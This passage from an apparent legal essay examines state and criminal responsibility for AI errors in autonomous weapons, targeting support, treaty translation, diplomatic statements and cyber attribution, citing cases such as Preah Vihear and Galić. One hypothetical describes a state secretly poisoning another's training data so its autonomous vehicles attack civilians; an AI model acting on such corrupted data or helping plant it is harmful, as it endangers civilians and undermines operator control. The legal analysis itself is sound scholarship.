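Deeks would put the burden of proving all this on A. That matters because A holds the test records and because its engineers may never find out why the software failed. A should also switch the vehicles off and test them again, since it would struggle to justify a second sinking as reasonable.

Even if A acted reasonably, it might have to pay. Under Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that successfully invokes a general defence may still owe compensation for material loss. Deeks notes that lawyers dispute whether this rule covers a reasonable mistake.

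A might also plead *force majeure*, one of those general defences. Article 23 defines it as an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. A state cannot use the defence if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it assumed the risk. Albader (2023) considers the defence for AI errors in war in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*. The defence would probably fail here, because A designed the software, armed the vehicles and left them at sea. Malfunction is a known risk of any such system, even if nobody could have predicted this particular fault.

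### A system poisoned by another state

In the next case, State B secretly corrupts the data State A uses to train its vehicles. B knows that the vehicles may fire at harmless objects as a result, but does not necessarily want them to. The vehicles then attack a naval operations centre and a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers, both belonging to State C.

A's responsibility depends partly on when B interfered. If B interfered before A's legal review and tests, A is probably responsible, provided that a reasonable state would have protected its data and run tests that exposed the problem. If B hacked the vehicles after A had thoroughly tested and secured them, A can argue that it met the standard of care.

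*Force majeure* is also more plausible in that version, because a hostile state took control of the weapon. Deeks reports that some lawyers would say A took reasonable precautions and did not contribute to the error, while others would say that anyone who deploys an autonomous weapon should foresee hacking. The second view seems stronger if the attack was crude and familiar, and weaker if B used a method that no competent security team had heard of.

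A could also try to plead coercion. Under Article 18, a state that coerces another into an act is responsible for that act if it knows the circumstances. But coercion ordinarily means pressure that the coerced government is aware of, and A's government was unaware of any. Deeks thinks "hijacking" is a better description.

B's corruption of the data would more naturally be classed as an unlawful intervention in A's affairs, since few lawyers would call it a use of force in itself. The argument that B also caused an unlawful use of force against C is much stronger if B could foresee that the vehicles might launch missiles, and here B knew they might. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates two tests that a tribunal might apply. Factual causation requires that the harm would not have happened without B's conduct, and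 legal causation requires a link that is direct, foreseeable and significant enough to justify responsibility. B's sabotage seems to meet both tests, although the missiles were A's. B also arguably violated the law of war by enabling an indiscriminate attack without taking any steps to protect civilians.

Meanwhile, C has to decide whether to respond with force. If C believes A's explanation, a forcible response is unnecessary and so not lawful self-defence. A should contact C at once and may have to show C its technical records, including some it would rather keep secret.

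### Two systems that provoke each other

The last case has no obvious aggressor. A's vehicles approach some of B's just outside A's territorial sea and use active sonar to study them. B's vehicles jam the sonar, as their designers intended. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vehicles return fire at anything that shoots towards them, and they sink A's vehicles.

Neither state programmed its vehicles to commit an obvious violation. The US Navy does not consider warning shots a use of force, and B's vehicles were in international waters when they came under fire. Deeks finds it hard to say whether B lawfully defended itself, especially since no human life was at risk. A's design looks worse, because jamming is not particularly threatening and A could have had its vehicles give other warnings before they fired.

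Both states could say that they never expected two autonomous systems to meet, and Deeks allows that in 2015 this might have been *force majeure*. But many navies now use such vehicles, so an encounter is easy to foresee, and Deeks thinks the better argument is that both states were unreasonable not to plan for one. If a tribunal found that B had fired unlawfully, it could still reduce the compensation because A's carelessness contributed to the loss.

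### The "abundance of caution" standard

Deeks would require more checks before a state lets software start using force. Testers should demand very high confidence in the system's performance, friendly hackers should try to break into it, and the state should run it against a rival system, either its own or an ally's. Reasonableness might already require all this. If governments think it doesn't, Deeks proposes that they adopt a higher standard, an "abundance of caution", as they sometimes do for environmental and other hazards that scientists do not fully understand.

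These checks would very likely have prevented the errors in all three cases. Trials against a rival system, for example, might have revealed the exchange of jamming and warning shots before anyone lost a vessel. The checks are also a modest burden compared with an accidental war.

The main objection is that states have not accepted this standard. State practice is so limited that even the baseline of reasonableness is tentative, and a court could not hold a government to a rule that only scholars have proposed. Governments may also resist because a slower programme could leave them exposed to a less careful rival. For now, the checks are best understood as evidence of whether a state acted reasonably. A state could more easily defend its decision if it had made them, and would have to explain why if it skipped an easy, well-known test.

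### When a leader has minutes to decide

Deeks presumes that the same standard would apply if A had used a decision-support system. But a human decision changes what a tribunal would examine. The leader's order is plainly an act of the state, and whether it was reasonable matters as well as the quality of the software.

A state would find it almost impossible to plead *force majeure*. A false warning may make a strike seem wise or urgent, but it does not make it materially impossible for the leader to hold fire.

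Reasonableness would depend largely on what other information the leader had. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and real attacks come about once in 30 years. The system would produce about 11 false alarms for every real attack. A leader who knew only that the system was rarely wrong could badly overestimate the danger, so a reasonable state would arrange for a second, independent sensor and for staff who report what it shows. If the second sensor showed no attack and an aide failed to mention it, the leader may be blameless, but the state would face the same difficulty the United States faced over the *Vincennes*.

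Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, note that machine learning can calculate the risks of competing choices. A system might therefore report an attack and also recommend immediate retaliation. The leader needs to judge the two separately, because even a real attack does not justify every response. Trying to shoot down a reported missile over one's own territory does little harm if the missile turns out not to exist. Bombing the country that supposedly launched it would do much more harm, and may be unnecessary if the leader can first raise the alert, disperse aircraft or telephone the other government.

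Milanovic's limited defence would fit some of these decisions badly. A leader with four minutes to decide has more than "no moment of deliberation", and the state may have caused the lack of time itself by keeping its forces in a posture where they must fire early or be lost. A government that chose such a posture in peacetime had years to consider what a false alarm would do, and a tribunal could fairly judge that choice along with the leader's decision. The time pressure is greatest with nuclear weapons, over which several governments have promised to keep human control.

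If another state planted the false warning, it can argue that a free human choice came between the sabotage and the strike, an argument it could not make if a machine had fired by itself. The argument is weak because a false warning is meant to make somebody act on it, so the saboteur should have foreseen a strike.

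## Errors in diplomacy: treaties, statements and accusations

A wrong word in a diplomatic paper rarely kills anyone, but it can make a state lose territory or bind it to a promise its government never meant to make. The law excuses such errors less readily than mistaken attacks in war, where a careful officer's reasonable mistake may not be a breach. A government that signs a treaty, gives another state its word or retaliates for a supposed wrong must usually accept the consequences if it was misinformed.

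Foreign ministries already use AI for everyday text. By 2025 the US State Department had given its staff an internal chatbot, StateChat, that can draft emails, translate documents and summarise reports. In a well-known case outside diplomacy, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed in 2025 to repay part of its fee for a report it had prepared for Australia's employment department with the help of a language model. The report cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. No publicly known dispute between states has arisen from an AI error in a treaty, a diplomatic note or a minister's statement. The law that would apply to such a dispute comes from older disputes over a map, a conversation and a series of public statements.

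### Who can commit a state to a treaty

Under Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can perform every act needed to conclude a treaty without showing authorisation. Without authorisation, an ambassador can only adopt the text of a treaty with the host state, which settles its wording but does not bind the ambassador's state. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document from the competent authority naming them as the state's representative.

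Neither a translation system nor the desk officer who runs it can bind the state. If someone without authority signs a treaty, Article 8 gives the signature no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Under the rule for wrongful acts, by contrast, an official who exceeds their authority can still make the state responsible.

A more realistic danger is that an authorized negotiator signs a faulty text. If a ministry forbids its negotiators to sign a machine-translated treaty until a linguist has checked it, and a negotiator with full powers ignores the rule, the state is still bound. Under Article 47, a restriction on a negotiator's authority matters only if the other side knew of it before the negotiator gave the state's consent. A breach of domestic law matters only if it was manifest and concerned a fundamentally important rule about who may conclude treaties, and an internal rule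 on machine translation would hardly qualify. The ministry could protect itself by telling the other government about the restriction in advance, or by signing subject to ratification, which leaves time to check the text again before the state is bound.

### When an error undoes consent

Article 48 allows a state to invalidate its consent to a treaty because of an error, but only if the error concerns a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist when the parties concluded the treaty and that formed an essential basis of its consent. The state cannot rely on the error if its own conduct contributed to it, or if the circumstances should have alerted it to a possible mistake. An error that affects only the wording leaves the treaty valid, and the parties correct the text.

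The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962). In 1904 Siam (now Thailand) and France, which conducted Cambodia's foreign relations, agreed that the border between Siam and Cambodia in the Dangrek mountains would follow the watershed, the line that separates the streams flowing down either side. A joint commission was to fix its exact course. Siam lacked the means to map the area and asked French officers to do it. One of the eleven maps they completed in 1907 showed the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side. Thailand later argued that the true watershed put the temple on the Thai side.

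The court accepted that the map was not binding when the French produced it, because the joint commission had stopped work months earlier and never approved it. The map mattered because of how Siam responded to it. The Siamese government received fifty sets of the maps, and its interior minister thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies for provincial governors. No one objected. In 1934–35 Thailand carried out its own survey, which in its view showed that the map departed from the watershed. Two years later its survey department still published a map that placed the temple in Cambodia. Thailand did not raise doubts about the French map with the other side until 1958.

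The judges held that Thailand had accepted the map and could not plead error. They said a state cannot make that plea if it contributed to the error, could have avoided it, or had notice that something might be wrong. The Siamese authorities had entrusted the mapping to French officers and accepted the result "without any independent investigation". Anyone responsible for checking the map could have seen that its line ran well north of the escarpment where Thailand said the watershed obviously lay. Thailand also claimed that only minor officials with no training in cartography had seen the maps. The court found that several senior people had seen them, including the foreign minister, and added that if Siam had left the maps to minor officials, it did so at its own risk.

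This reasoning applies easily to a ministry that gives technical work to a capable outside system and then signs the result. The ministry could not excuse itself by saying that the model usually performs well, or that the only person who looked at the output was a junior official who couldn't read the other language.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana* treats the words of the 1904 treaty as the source of each side's title. On this view, the line on the maps was merely the "physical implementation" of those words, so an error could invalidate it. This has some appeal, since a draughtsman's mistake should not normally override what two governments agreed. The majority answered that the two governments were free to adopt a line that departed from the watershed, and had done so. Thailand had also benefited from a settled frontier for fifty years, and France and Cambodia had relied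 on its acceptance of the line.

Article 48 is slightly easier to satisfy than the test in the 1962 judgment, because it does not require that the state could not have avoided the error. This could matter for AI translation. A bilingual reader could catch almost any mistranslation, so the plea of error would nearly always fail under the court's wording. Under Article 48, a state might argue that failing to catch a mistake is not the same as contributing to it. But a ministry that chose the software, gave it the text and skipped the human check has probably contributed by any ordinary meaning of the word. The state would have a stronger argument if both governments had appointed a neutral translator who used AI without telling either of them.

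### A boundary clause that the software changed

In a hypothetical case, State A lies west of a river and State B lies east of it. Upstream, the river splits into a western and an eastern branch, with a valley between them. The delegations negotiate in English and agree that the boundary will follow the western branch, which gives the valley to B. A's ministry then uses a translation system to produce the version in its own language, but the system writes "eastern" instead of "western", so that version gives the valley to A. The foreign ministers sign both versions, and the treaty makes them equally authoritative.

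If both governments recognise the slip, they can easily correct it under Article 79 by initialling a correction in the text, exchanging documents that set out the change, or signing a corrected version of the whole treaty. The article expressly covers a mismatch between two language versions. Unless the two governments decide otherwise, the corrected text replaces the faulty one from the beginning, so A never owned the valley.

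However, correction requires agreement, and A's government may refuse after its newspapers have celebrated the new territory. A tribunal would then have to interpret the treaty under Article 33. It would presume that the two versions mean the same thing, and try to resolve the difference through the treaty's context and purpose and, where necessary, the record of the negotiations. If that failed, it would adopt the meaning that best reconciled the texts. Since "western" and "eastern" can't be reconciled, the tribunal would probably rely on the minutes of the talks and any map the delegates used, and decide for B. If the treaty had provided that the English version prevails, the mistranslation would have made no difference. Such a clause is easy to include and is the best protection against this kind of error.

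Article 48 would become relevant if the mistake were about a fact. Suppose the translation is accurate, but A's delegation gave up the valley because an AI summary of a survey described it as empty. The software had skipped a table in the survey that listed a village of 600 of A's citizens. A would have to prove that it assumed nobody lived there and that this assumption was an essential basis of its consent. Minutes in which its delegates refused to cede any inhabited land would help a great deal.

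B could reply that, according to the International Court of Justice, a state cannot claim a change of frontier because an area turns out to be more important than anyone suspected. A could fairly answer that 600 people were already in the valley in the year of signature, so their presence is not a later discovery of its value. A would find it harder to explain why nobody opened the survey. It had the full document and chose to rely on a summary, so the plea would probably fail.

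A would not be much better off if B's ministry had made the summary in good faith, because Siam too had relied on the other side's experts. Deliberate deception would change the result, because Article 49 allows a state to withdraw its consent if another negotiating state's fraud induced it to sign, and makes no exception for careless victims. If B knew about the village and planted the false summary, A's failure to check would not defeat its claim.

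A state that has learned the facts can no longer plead error if it expressly accepts the treaty or acquiesces in it by its conduct, which can include delay. If A discovers the village in March and sends surveyors to mark out the boundary in June, B will argue that A has accepted it. To plead error, A must notify B in writing of what it proposes to do and why. B normally has at least three months to object. If they cannot settle the dispute within a year of the objection, either can start conciliation, but the conciliators' report would not bind them.

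If A won, the whole treaty would probably be invalid. A state can set aside a single clause only if, among other things, the clause was not an essential basis of the other side's consent, and B is unlikely to have signed the treaty without the clause that set the boundary. Each state could then require the other to restore the earlier position as far as possible. B's police would not have acted unlawfully merely by patrolling the valley in good faith before A raised its objection.

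In all of these versions, A does not commit a wrong by signing in error. It would become responsible if it stayed bound and refused to perform, for instance by keeping its own police in the valley.

### Promises by ministers

A few words from a foreign minister can have much the same effect as a treaty. In July 1919 Denmark was seeking recognition of its sovereignty over all of Greenland. Its envoy told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark had no reason to oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen, an Arctic territory, and was confident that Norway would make no difficulties over Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen replied orally that his government "would not make any difficulties". In 1931 Norway nevertheless proclaimed the occupation of part of eastern Greenland, and Denmark sued.

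The Permanent Court of International Justice, predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Denmark in 1933. In its judgment, reproduced by WorldCourts, the court considered it "beyond all dispute" that a state is bound by a reply like Ihlen's, which a foreign minister gives on his government's behalf to another state's diplomatic representative on a matter within his responsibilities.

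Norway also argued, in effect, that Ihlen had been badly informed. Denmark had not told him that it would extend its trading monopoly to the whole island, shutting out Norwegian hunters and fishermen, and Norway maintained that he would have refused had he known. The court rejected Norway's claim that it could not have foreseen this. The United States had understood the same consequence from a similar Danish request in 1915, and the monopoly dated from a time when Denmark and Norway had governed Greenland together. Judge Dionisio Anzilotti, who dissented on other grounds, doubted that there had been any mistake. He wrote that a mistake would have to be "of an excusable character" to undo the agreement, and that Norway's government was the least likely of any to be ignorant of how Denmark ran Greenland.

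A minister who relies on an AI briefing could easily end up in Ihlen's position. A model might summarize forty pages of correspondence in one and leave out a sentence about fishing rights, and the minister might then tell the ambassador that there is no objection. The other government sees only the minister's answer, while the missing sentence is in the ministry's own files. Excusing the minister would make the other state bear the consequences of a poor summary it had no way of knowing about.

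Ihlen was answering a request, and lawyers still argue over whether his words were a unilateral act or part of an agreement. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, which Australia and New Zealand brought against France, the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that a state can bind itself by public declaration alone. The French president and ministers had announced an end to atmospheric nuclear tests through a communiqué, a diplomatic note, a letter, a press conference and a speech at the United Nations. The court read these statements together as one commitment and held that it made no difference whether a statement was oral or written.

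The International Law Commission (2006) drew on these and other cases for its guiding principles on unilateral declarations. A declaration can create an obligation if the state makes it publicly and shows that it intends to be bound. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can always make one. Other officials may be authorised to do so within their own fields, so a transport minister might commit the state on aviation. The terms must be clear and specific, and if there is doubt, the obligation is read narrowly. The circumstances and the reactions of other states also affect what the declaration legally commits the state to.

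These principles apply regardless of who, or what, wrote the first draft. Suppose State A is filling a reservoir on a river that flows into State B. Officials want the foreign minister to announce that A "will consider suspending" the filling while experts study the effects downstream. The drafting system shortens this to "will suspend the filling until the study is complete", and the minister reads it out at a press conference. The statement is public and specific, and the minister has the authority to speak for A. The minister intended something different, but other states can judge whether A meant to be bound only from the words and the setting. A would probably be bound unless something else in the speech showed that the government had not yet decided.

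A software-written announcement that A "looks forward to a fair solution for all who depend on the river" would not commit A to anything, however warm the wording. A chatbot on the ministry's website could not bind A either, because it holds no office with the power to do so. If an official with the necessary authority repeated the chatbot's answer to B's ambassador, that would be a new statement by the official and could have legal effect.

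Domestic rules also give little protection here. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent a note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later annulled under Colombian law because the minister lacked the authority to make the commitment, but the International Law Commission observed that Colombia had not challenged the note's validity internationally.

### Taking a promise back

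A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. The Commission's non-exhaustive list of relevant factors includes any terms in the declaration about withdrawal, how far other states have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

The principles do not mention error. United Nations records show that in the late 1990s the Commission planned to study possible grounds for invalidating such declarations, but the only ground in the final text is conflict with a peremptory norm, a fundamental rule that no state may set aside. A lawyer could apply Article 48 by analogy, as the Commission itself drew on the law of treaties for other points. The article's exceptions would then apply too, and a ministry that let an unchecked draft reach the minister would again have contributed to its own mistake.

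A quick correction is therefore likely to help A more than any doctrine of error. If A's ministry issues one within an hour, B has had no time to act on the promise, and the correction is good evidence that A never meant to bind itself. After six months, B may have cancelled the emergency wells it was going to dig for its farmers, and withdrawal would leave the farmers without water. A would then need a much stronger reason to withdraw than a machine's omission of the word "consider".

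A state can also commit itself by staying silent, so software that sorts incoming messages deserves as much care as software that writes outgoing ones. In 1949 France sent Thailand three notes about Thai keepers stationed at Preah Vihear, one of which set out the French claim to the temple, and it sent another in 1950. Thailand answered none of them. The International Court of Justice counted this among the facts showing that Thailand had not been prepared to deny the claim through diplomatic channels. If a ministry's system files such a note as routine correspondence and nobody replies, a court may later infer consent. One missed note would be weak evidence, but a system that misfiles the first is likely to misfile the reminders too.

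### Accusing the wrong state

After a cyberattack, analysts may use AI to compare the malicious code with code from earlier attacks, trace the servers and estimate who was responsible. Attackers can mislead the analysts by copying another group's code or routing traffic through a neighbour's computers. If the government then blames the wrong state, the legal consequences depend mostly on what the government does next.

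International law does not require proof for many hostile responses. The International Law Commission uses the term retorsion for conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation, such as limiting diplomatic contacts or ending voluntary aid. A government that cuts an aid programme because of a false AI report treats an innocent state unfairly, but does not break international law unless it had promised to continue the aid. It will mainly lose credibility, especially the next time it asks allies to believe an accusation.

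Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement or freezing another state's assets. International law lets an injured state use them to make the responsible state stop its wrongful conduct and provide reparation. Under Article 49 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the target must actually be responsible for a wrongful act. The commentary calls this an objective standard, and a state that relies on its own assessment acts "at its own risk". If the assessment is wrong, the countermeasure is not justified and the state may be responsible for its own breach.

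On this reading, even a careful mistake is no defence. The Commission warned against reading an arbitration between the United States and France over air services as permission to act whether or not a breach had occurred. A government might cite the tribunal's remark that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" towards others. But France had breached the agreement, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a mistaken belief would have been enough. The Commission's main text refers to any "incorrect assessment", which suggests that even a justified belief would not be enough, although a lawyer might infer the opposite from a footnote rejecting reliance on an "unjustified belief".

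The rule may seem harsh on the victim of a cyberattack, who must often decide on incomplete evidence while the attacker hides. A defence of reasonable mistake would encourage victims to respond and might deter some attacks. But it would make an innocent state bear the loss, and it would reward attackers who leave false clues. The strict rule is easier to justify here than it would be for self-defence against a supposed missile attack, because a government considering a trade suspension usually has days or weeks to check.

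In another invented case, a system attributes the shutdown of State A's largest port to State B with 92 per cent confidence. A responds by suspending an agreement that gives B's airlines landing rights. In fact, State C shut down the port using servers in B. A has breached the agreement without justification, and must restore the rights and compensate B for its loss. B is now the injured state and may be entitled to take countermeasures of its own. C has harmed A both by shutting down the port and through A's reaction, but A can't use C's deception to avoid its obligations to B.

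The conditions on countermeasures reduce the damage from such mistakes. A must first call on B to comply with its obligations and offer to negotiate, which gives B a chance to produce server logs or invite A's investigators to inspect the machines. The measures must not involve force, must be proportionate, and should be as reversible as possible. A can restore landing rights within a week, but it may be unable to recover seized property it has already sold. A must also respect the inviolability of B's diplomats, so it cannot search the embassy's computers for proof.

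Even if A were right about B, its response could still breach its obligations to other states. If A had also promised State D that D's passengers could fly through B's airports on the suspended routes, B's guilt would be no defence against D. D would have no legal complaint if it had no such right and its companies merely lost business. A system that recommends a response would therefore need to consider A's agreements with other states as well as the evidence against B.

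## Criminal and disciplinary liability of operators and commanders

A state can owe reparation for a mistaken strike even if nobody identifies a guilty officer. A criminal conviction requires a particular defendant and proof of what that person did, knew and intended. Misreading a treaty or promising too much to an ambassador is not an international crime, so criminal law matters mainly for errors in war.

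### What the prosecution must prove

Someone who relied on bad targeting advice could be charged with attacking civilians, launching an indiscriminate attack, or launching a disproportionate one. To convict for attacking civilians, a court must find that the accused directed an attack at people or objects that were in fact civilian, and did so with the required state of mind.

Additional Protocol I treats disproportionate attacks as one kind of indiscriminate attack, which helps explain how the UN mission could reach the same conclusion about Minab and Lamerd for different reasons. At Lamerd, according to Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the mission objected to the choice of a weapon that spreads fragments over a wide area.

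Failing to check a target is not a separate international crime. Rona, who took part in drafting the Rome Statute's Elements of Crimes, recalls that the drafters left it out because they thought the standards too vague to justify punishment. But in the Asser Institute's article on Minab, Bo argues that a gross failure to check a target can help prove that the accused meant to hit civilians, knew they would be hit, or knowingly ran the risk.

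### Where recklessness is enough

Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker does it "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. In the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" covers recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification. It does not cover ordinary negligence, which means missing a risk that a careful person would have seen.

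The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal took the same view. Its 1998 *Delalić* judgment, on killings in a prison camp, held that a court can infer intention from "the taking of an excessive risk which demonstrates recklessness" (quoted in Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*). In 2003 the tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo for almost two years. The trial judges said that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. They also required proof that a reasonable person in the attacker's position could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

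These cases give weaker support for prosecuting a targeting error than the quotations suggest. The victims in *Delalić* were prisoners, and Galić's troops attacked civilians month after month, so neither conviction depended on a single honest misidentification. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021), which begins with the Kunduz hospital strike, questions whether the recklessness standard deserves its wide acceptance as customary law. Kumar acknowledges that experts disagree, but relies on the Red Cross study of customary law and on the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who wrote in 1999 that a court may convict someone who shells a town while taking "a high and unjustifiable risk" of killing civilians.

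The standard is also less settled for indiscriminate attacks. Article 85 makes these a grave breach only if the attacker knows that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. The Red Cross study lists launching an indiscriminate attack that kills or injures civilians as a customary crime, without requiring that knowledge. The UN mission's finding on Minab closely follows the customary wording, so a defence lawyer would probably argue that the mission had chosen the version of the crime that is easier to prove.

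### Intent and knowledge in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, is stricter. It punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians or civilian objects, and it punishes a disproportionate attack only if the accused knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Rona counts indiscriminate attacks among the conduct the Statute covers, but the Statute does not list them as a separate crime. A prosecutor would have to charge such an attack as one directed at civilians or as a disproportionate one.

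Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the *Bemba* case in 2009, the court's judges held that foreseeing that a consequence might occur is not enough, so recklessness does not suffice for most crimes. They rejected a broader reading that another panel had adopted two years earlier.

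Under Article 32, a mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, excludes guilt if it negates the mental element of the crime. An officer who honestly believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack a school, even if a glance at a recent photograph would have corrected the belief. The same careless belief would probably put the officer's state in breach of the duty to verify. Carelessness still matters as evidence, because judges may not accept that anyone really held such a foolish belief.

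A decision-support system can make knowledge harder to prove. Suppose it predicts two civilian deaths, the commander believes the figure, and forty people die. The commander did not know that the harm would be clearly excessive. The judges in *Galić* used a more objective test. They asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A commander who ignored live video of a crowded market could fail that test whatever figure the software gave.

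Rona points out that the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over the Minab strike because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Some other countries can prosecute foreigners for war crimes committed abroad, so Americans involved in the strike might risk prosecution when they travel. The legal standard would depend partly on the prosecuting country's law. German law, for example, treats accepting a foreseen risk as a form of intent.

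### American military and criminal law

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs American service members, does not list war crimes. Prosecutors charge ordinary offences instead, so a soldier who kills a prisoner faces an ordinary murder charge. American military lawyers generally take "willfully" to mean deliberately, according to Kumar, and on that reading recklessness would not be enough for a war crime.

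The Code does punish some unintended killings. An act that shows wanton disregard for human life can be murder, and a death caused by culpable negligence can be involuntary manslaughter. These offences fit a soldier who fires a rifle into a crowded bar better than one who selects targets, because even a lawful airstrike is extremely dangerous to human life. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom Kumar quotes, compares using such charges for targeting decisions to "forcing a square peg through a round hole".

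Civilians as well as soldiers can face charges under the federal War Crimes Act. According to Just Security, the Act excludes liability for collateral damage and for deaths in a lawful attack. But Rona argues that failing to take precautions can be a crime under the Act, because it incorporates Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations. That article requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to protect certain buildings where they can, including those devoted to religion, the arts, scientific work or charity. Schools are not on the list, but Rona thinks a school in an Islamic republic could qualify.

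This ingenious argument would cover carelessness that the Rome Statute excludes. But criminal courts normally read offences narrowly, and a defendant could fairly object that the text does not mention schools. Rona sees no prospect of a prosecution under the present administration. However, the Act allows the death penalty when a war crime causes death, so there is no time limit for prosecution and a later administration could bring charges.

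### The reply that a mistake is not a crime

American officials have answered the allegations about Minab mainly by denying intent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States would not deliberately target a school or civilians. Just Security concluded in March that an error that began with an old database entry falls well short of the Rome Statute's standard if nobody in the targeting chain knew the building was a school.

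*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026) argues that many critics alleged war crimes while key facts were missing. Nasu (2025) similarly argues in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* that rockets that destroy civilian housing in Ukraine do not always amount to an indiscriminate attack. The number of children killed, though it shows how grave the result was, does not establish what an officer in a distant headquarters knew.

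Recklessness can still be argued despite these objections, because a person can be honestly mistaken about a building and still have known that the information was unreliable. This is why more than 100 international law experts based in the United States made their war crime claim conditional. They said in April that the strike likely violated the law of war, and that it could also be a war crime if evidence emerged that those responsible had been reckless. The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026) also says the strike would be a war crime if intentional, and adds that recklessness "has been considered an appropriate standard".

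Bo goes further in the Asser Institute's article, arguing that the failure was so obvious and the result so foreseeable that it would be difficult to deny that the people who chose the target either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. This conclusion is premature, because the satellite images that plainly showed a school prove awareness only for someone who looked at them or deliberately avoided looking. The analyst who recorded the change in 2019 apparently knew about the school, but the officer who approved the strike may not have. A court can combine what different agencies knew when it judges the state, but it cannot convict the officer based on what the analyst knew.

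The UN mission's report has not ended this dispute. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, though it calls the American and Israeli attack on Iran an act of aggression and says both countries undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. In November, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) also discussed American accountability for the strike.

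### An analyst who accepts a wrong recommendation

Suppose a system recommends a strike on a building and shows the analyst a picture taken in 2013. The analyst marks the target as verified, and the building turns out to be a school.

An analyst who never noticed the date was negligent, but negligence is not enough for a war crime under the Protocol or the Rome Statute. If the analyst noticed it, thought that civilians might well have moved in, and passed the target on to clear a backlog, a court following the Yugoslavia tribunal could find recklessness, but the International Criminal Court would probably acquit. An analyst who recognised the playground and still passed the target as a barracks could be guilty under either approach. This could be so even if the pilot or missile crew were innocent, because the Rome Statute also covers a person who commits a crime through someone else.

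Trust in the software can therefore protect the accused. Erfan, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, writes that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. An analyst who sincerely expected a warning may not have been aware of any serious risk. The defence would be much weaker if users had been told in training materials that the software did not check dates. It would also be weaker under the part of *Galić* based on what a reasonable person could have believed.

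An analyst might also say that a superior had ordered staff to accept every recommendation that carried no warning. Rona argues that a subordinate who follows an order is criminally liable only if he or she knew it was unlawful, or if it was manifestly unlawful, like an order to kill prisoners. An order to trust a database is probably not manifestly unlawful.

### A commander who approves hundreds of targets a day

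American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, or more than 400 a day, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If one commander approves 400 targets a day, and tests have shown that about 1 per cent of the proposed targets are wrong, the commander can expect to approve four wrong targets a day and 120 in a month.

A prosecutor might argue that this commander knows civilians will die by mistake "in the ordinary course of events", in the words of Article 30 of the Rome Statute, since over the month such deaths are close to certain. But the Statute punishes directing an attack at civilians, and for each attack the commander has good reason to think the target is military. A court that looked at one strike at a time would almost certainly find no intent.

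The answer is less clear for recklessness. A risk of 1 per cent is not high for a single strike, and commanders have to accept some risk of error in any war. Whether the risk was justified depends on what reducing it would have required. Suppose the commander had a report showing that nearly all the errors came from entries more than five years old, of which there were ten a day, and that an analyst could check all ten in two and a half hours. Approving those entries unchecked in a planned campaign would be strong evidence of recklessness, and the overall error rate would no longer help the defence.

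### An official who removed a checking step

A senior official might abolish the rule that someone must look at a recent image before approving an old target. That decision may endanger more people than any one analyst's error, even though the official never sees a target list.

Kumar asks whether changes at the Pentagon amounted to "systematic recklessness". Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm. Erfan cites Bloomberg's finding that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Rona thinks those who set such policies may be easier to prosecute than those who carried out the strike. Rona also thinks Hegseth's remarks about "stupid rules of engagement" could become evidence if a prosecutor showed that they led to rule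 changes that caused the attack.

Such an official may deserve more blame than the operators, but proving a crime would be harder. The official launched no attack, so the prosecution would need to show that they ordered, planned or assisted one. To convict someone of ordering a crime, the Yugoslavia tribunal required proof that the person was aware of a substantial likelihood that it would be committed. A general expectation that fewer checks will mean more accidents does not meet that test. An official who had read a warning that one in five old entries now housed civilians, and then abolished the check to save time, would be at far greater risk of conviction.

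Rona proposes asking whether a commander "knew or should have known" that the policies would lead to violations. That wording resembles command responsibility, which has a further requirement on which the case could fail.

### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

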